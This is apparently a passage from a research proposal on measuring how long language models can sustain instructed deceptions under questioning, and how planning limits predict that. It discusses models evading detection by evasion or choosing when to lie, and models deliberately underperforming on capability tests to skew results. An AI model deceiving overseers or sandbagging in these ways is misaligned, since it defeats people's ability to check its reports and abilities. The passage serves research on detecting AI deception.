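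A separate consistency test, in which the model answers questions about an openly fictional character, could help predict how long its lies will last under questioning. If the model contradicts the character's history on 2% of questions, and mistakes are independent and always noticed, half of its false accounts should still be undetected after about 34 questions. The other limits suggest more specific predictions. A model that loses track of hidden facts should have particular trouble with questions that depend on what the questioner already knows. A model with short lookahead should make claims that a foreseeable later question will expose.

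More capable models may both plan further ahead and deceive for longer, even if one doesn't cause the other. The predictions therefore have to be more accurate than a simple forecast based on general capability. This is difficult to establish with only a dozen models, because a correlation of 0.7 between a measured limit and the duration of deception would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.9.

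Changing the limits within one model gives better evidence. The experimenter could allow the model more reasoning or give it an accurate list of its claims so far. If the list reduces contradictions in the consistency test from 2% to 1%, the simple prediction for the median length of a deception rises from 34 questions to 69. The interviews can then show whether deceptions last that much longer.

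The final check is to test the formula on new models and new games. For example, the researchers could choose their formula using eight models and two role-play games, then apply it unchanged to four newer models and a third game. A formula that worked only on the first eight models might have captured peculiarities of those models or games.

### Results for and against the link

The evidence for the link would be strong if the formula predicted how long deceptions last in the new game better than general capability did, and if notes or longer reasoning extended deceptions by about the predicted amount. Most failed deceptions should also end in contradictions, and should end sooner when the questioner asks difficult questions.

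If models with low measured limits regularly kept their false accounts intact through all 100 questions, that would be strong evidence against the link. The link would also be less likely if notes made models more consistent in the separate test but had no effect on how long their deceptions lasted. If most deceptions ended in confessions, the experiment would provide little evidence about planning limits.

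To measure the effect of evasion, a separate experiment should compare interviews in which the model may say it doesn't remember with interviews in which it must give a specific answer to every question. If deceptions last much longer when evasion is allowed, planning limits may restrict deception only when a questioner insists on details. That link would be narrower than the formula assumes, but still useful to an overseer who can insist on details.

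### What the games leave out

The interview tests only deception that the model is instructed to carry out and that the rules allow, so a model might perform differently when a lie would harm a real user. The questioner also knows that the other player may be lying, while a colleague reading a progress report usually does not suspect this.

A model deceiving people in real work could choose when to lie, avoid people who ask difficult questions, and wait until a simple story would be enough. In the interview, the experimenter makes all these choices for it. Real work also leaves records that an investigator can compare months later, so a false account that survives 100 questions in an afternoon might still fail. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating a result about a simplified model as a result about reality, and the same caution applies to these games.

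Deliberate underperformance could also distort the predictive test. If a model hid its ability only when the experimenter measured its planning limits, its deceptions would last much longer than predicted, and the link between planning limits and deception would appear false. If it also gave up its deceptions early, the predictions could look accurate even though neither measurement reflected what it could do.
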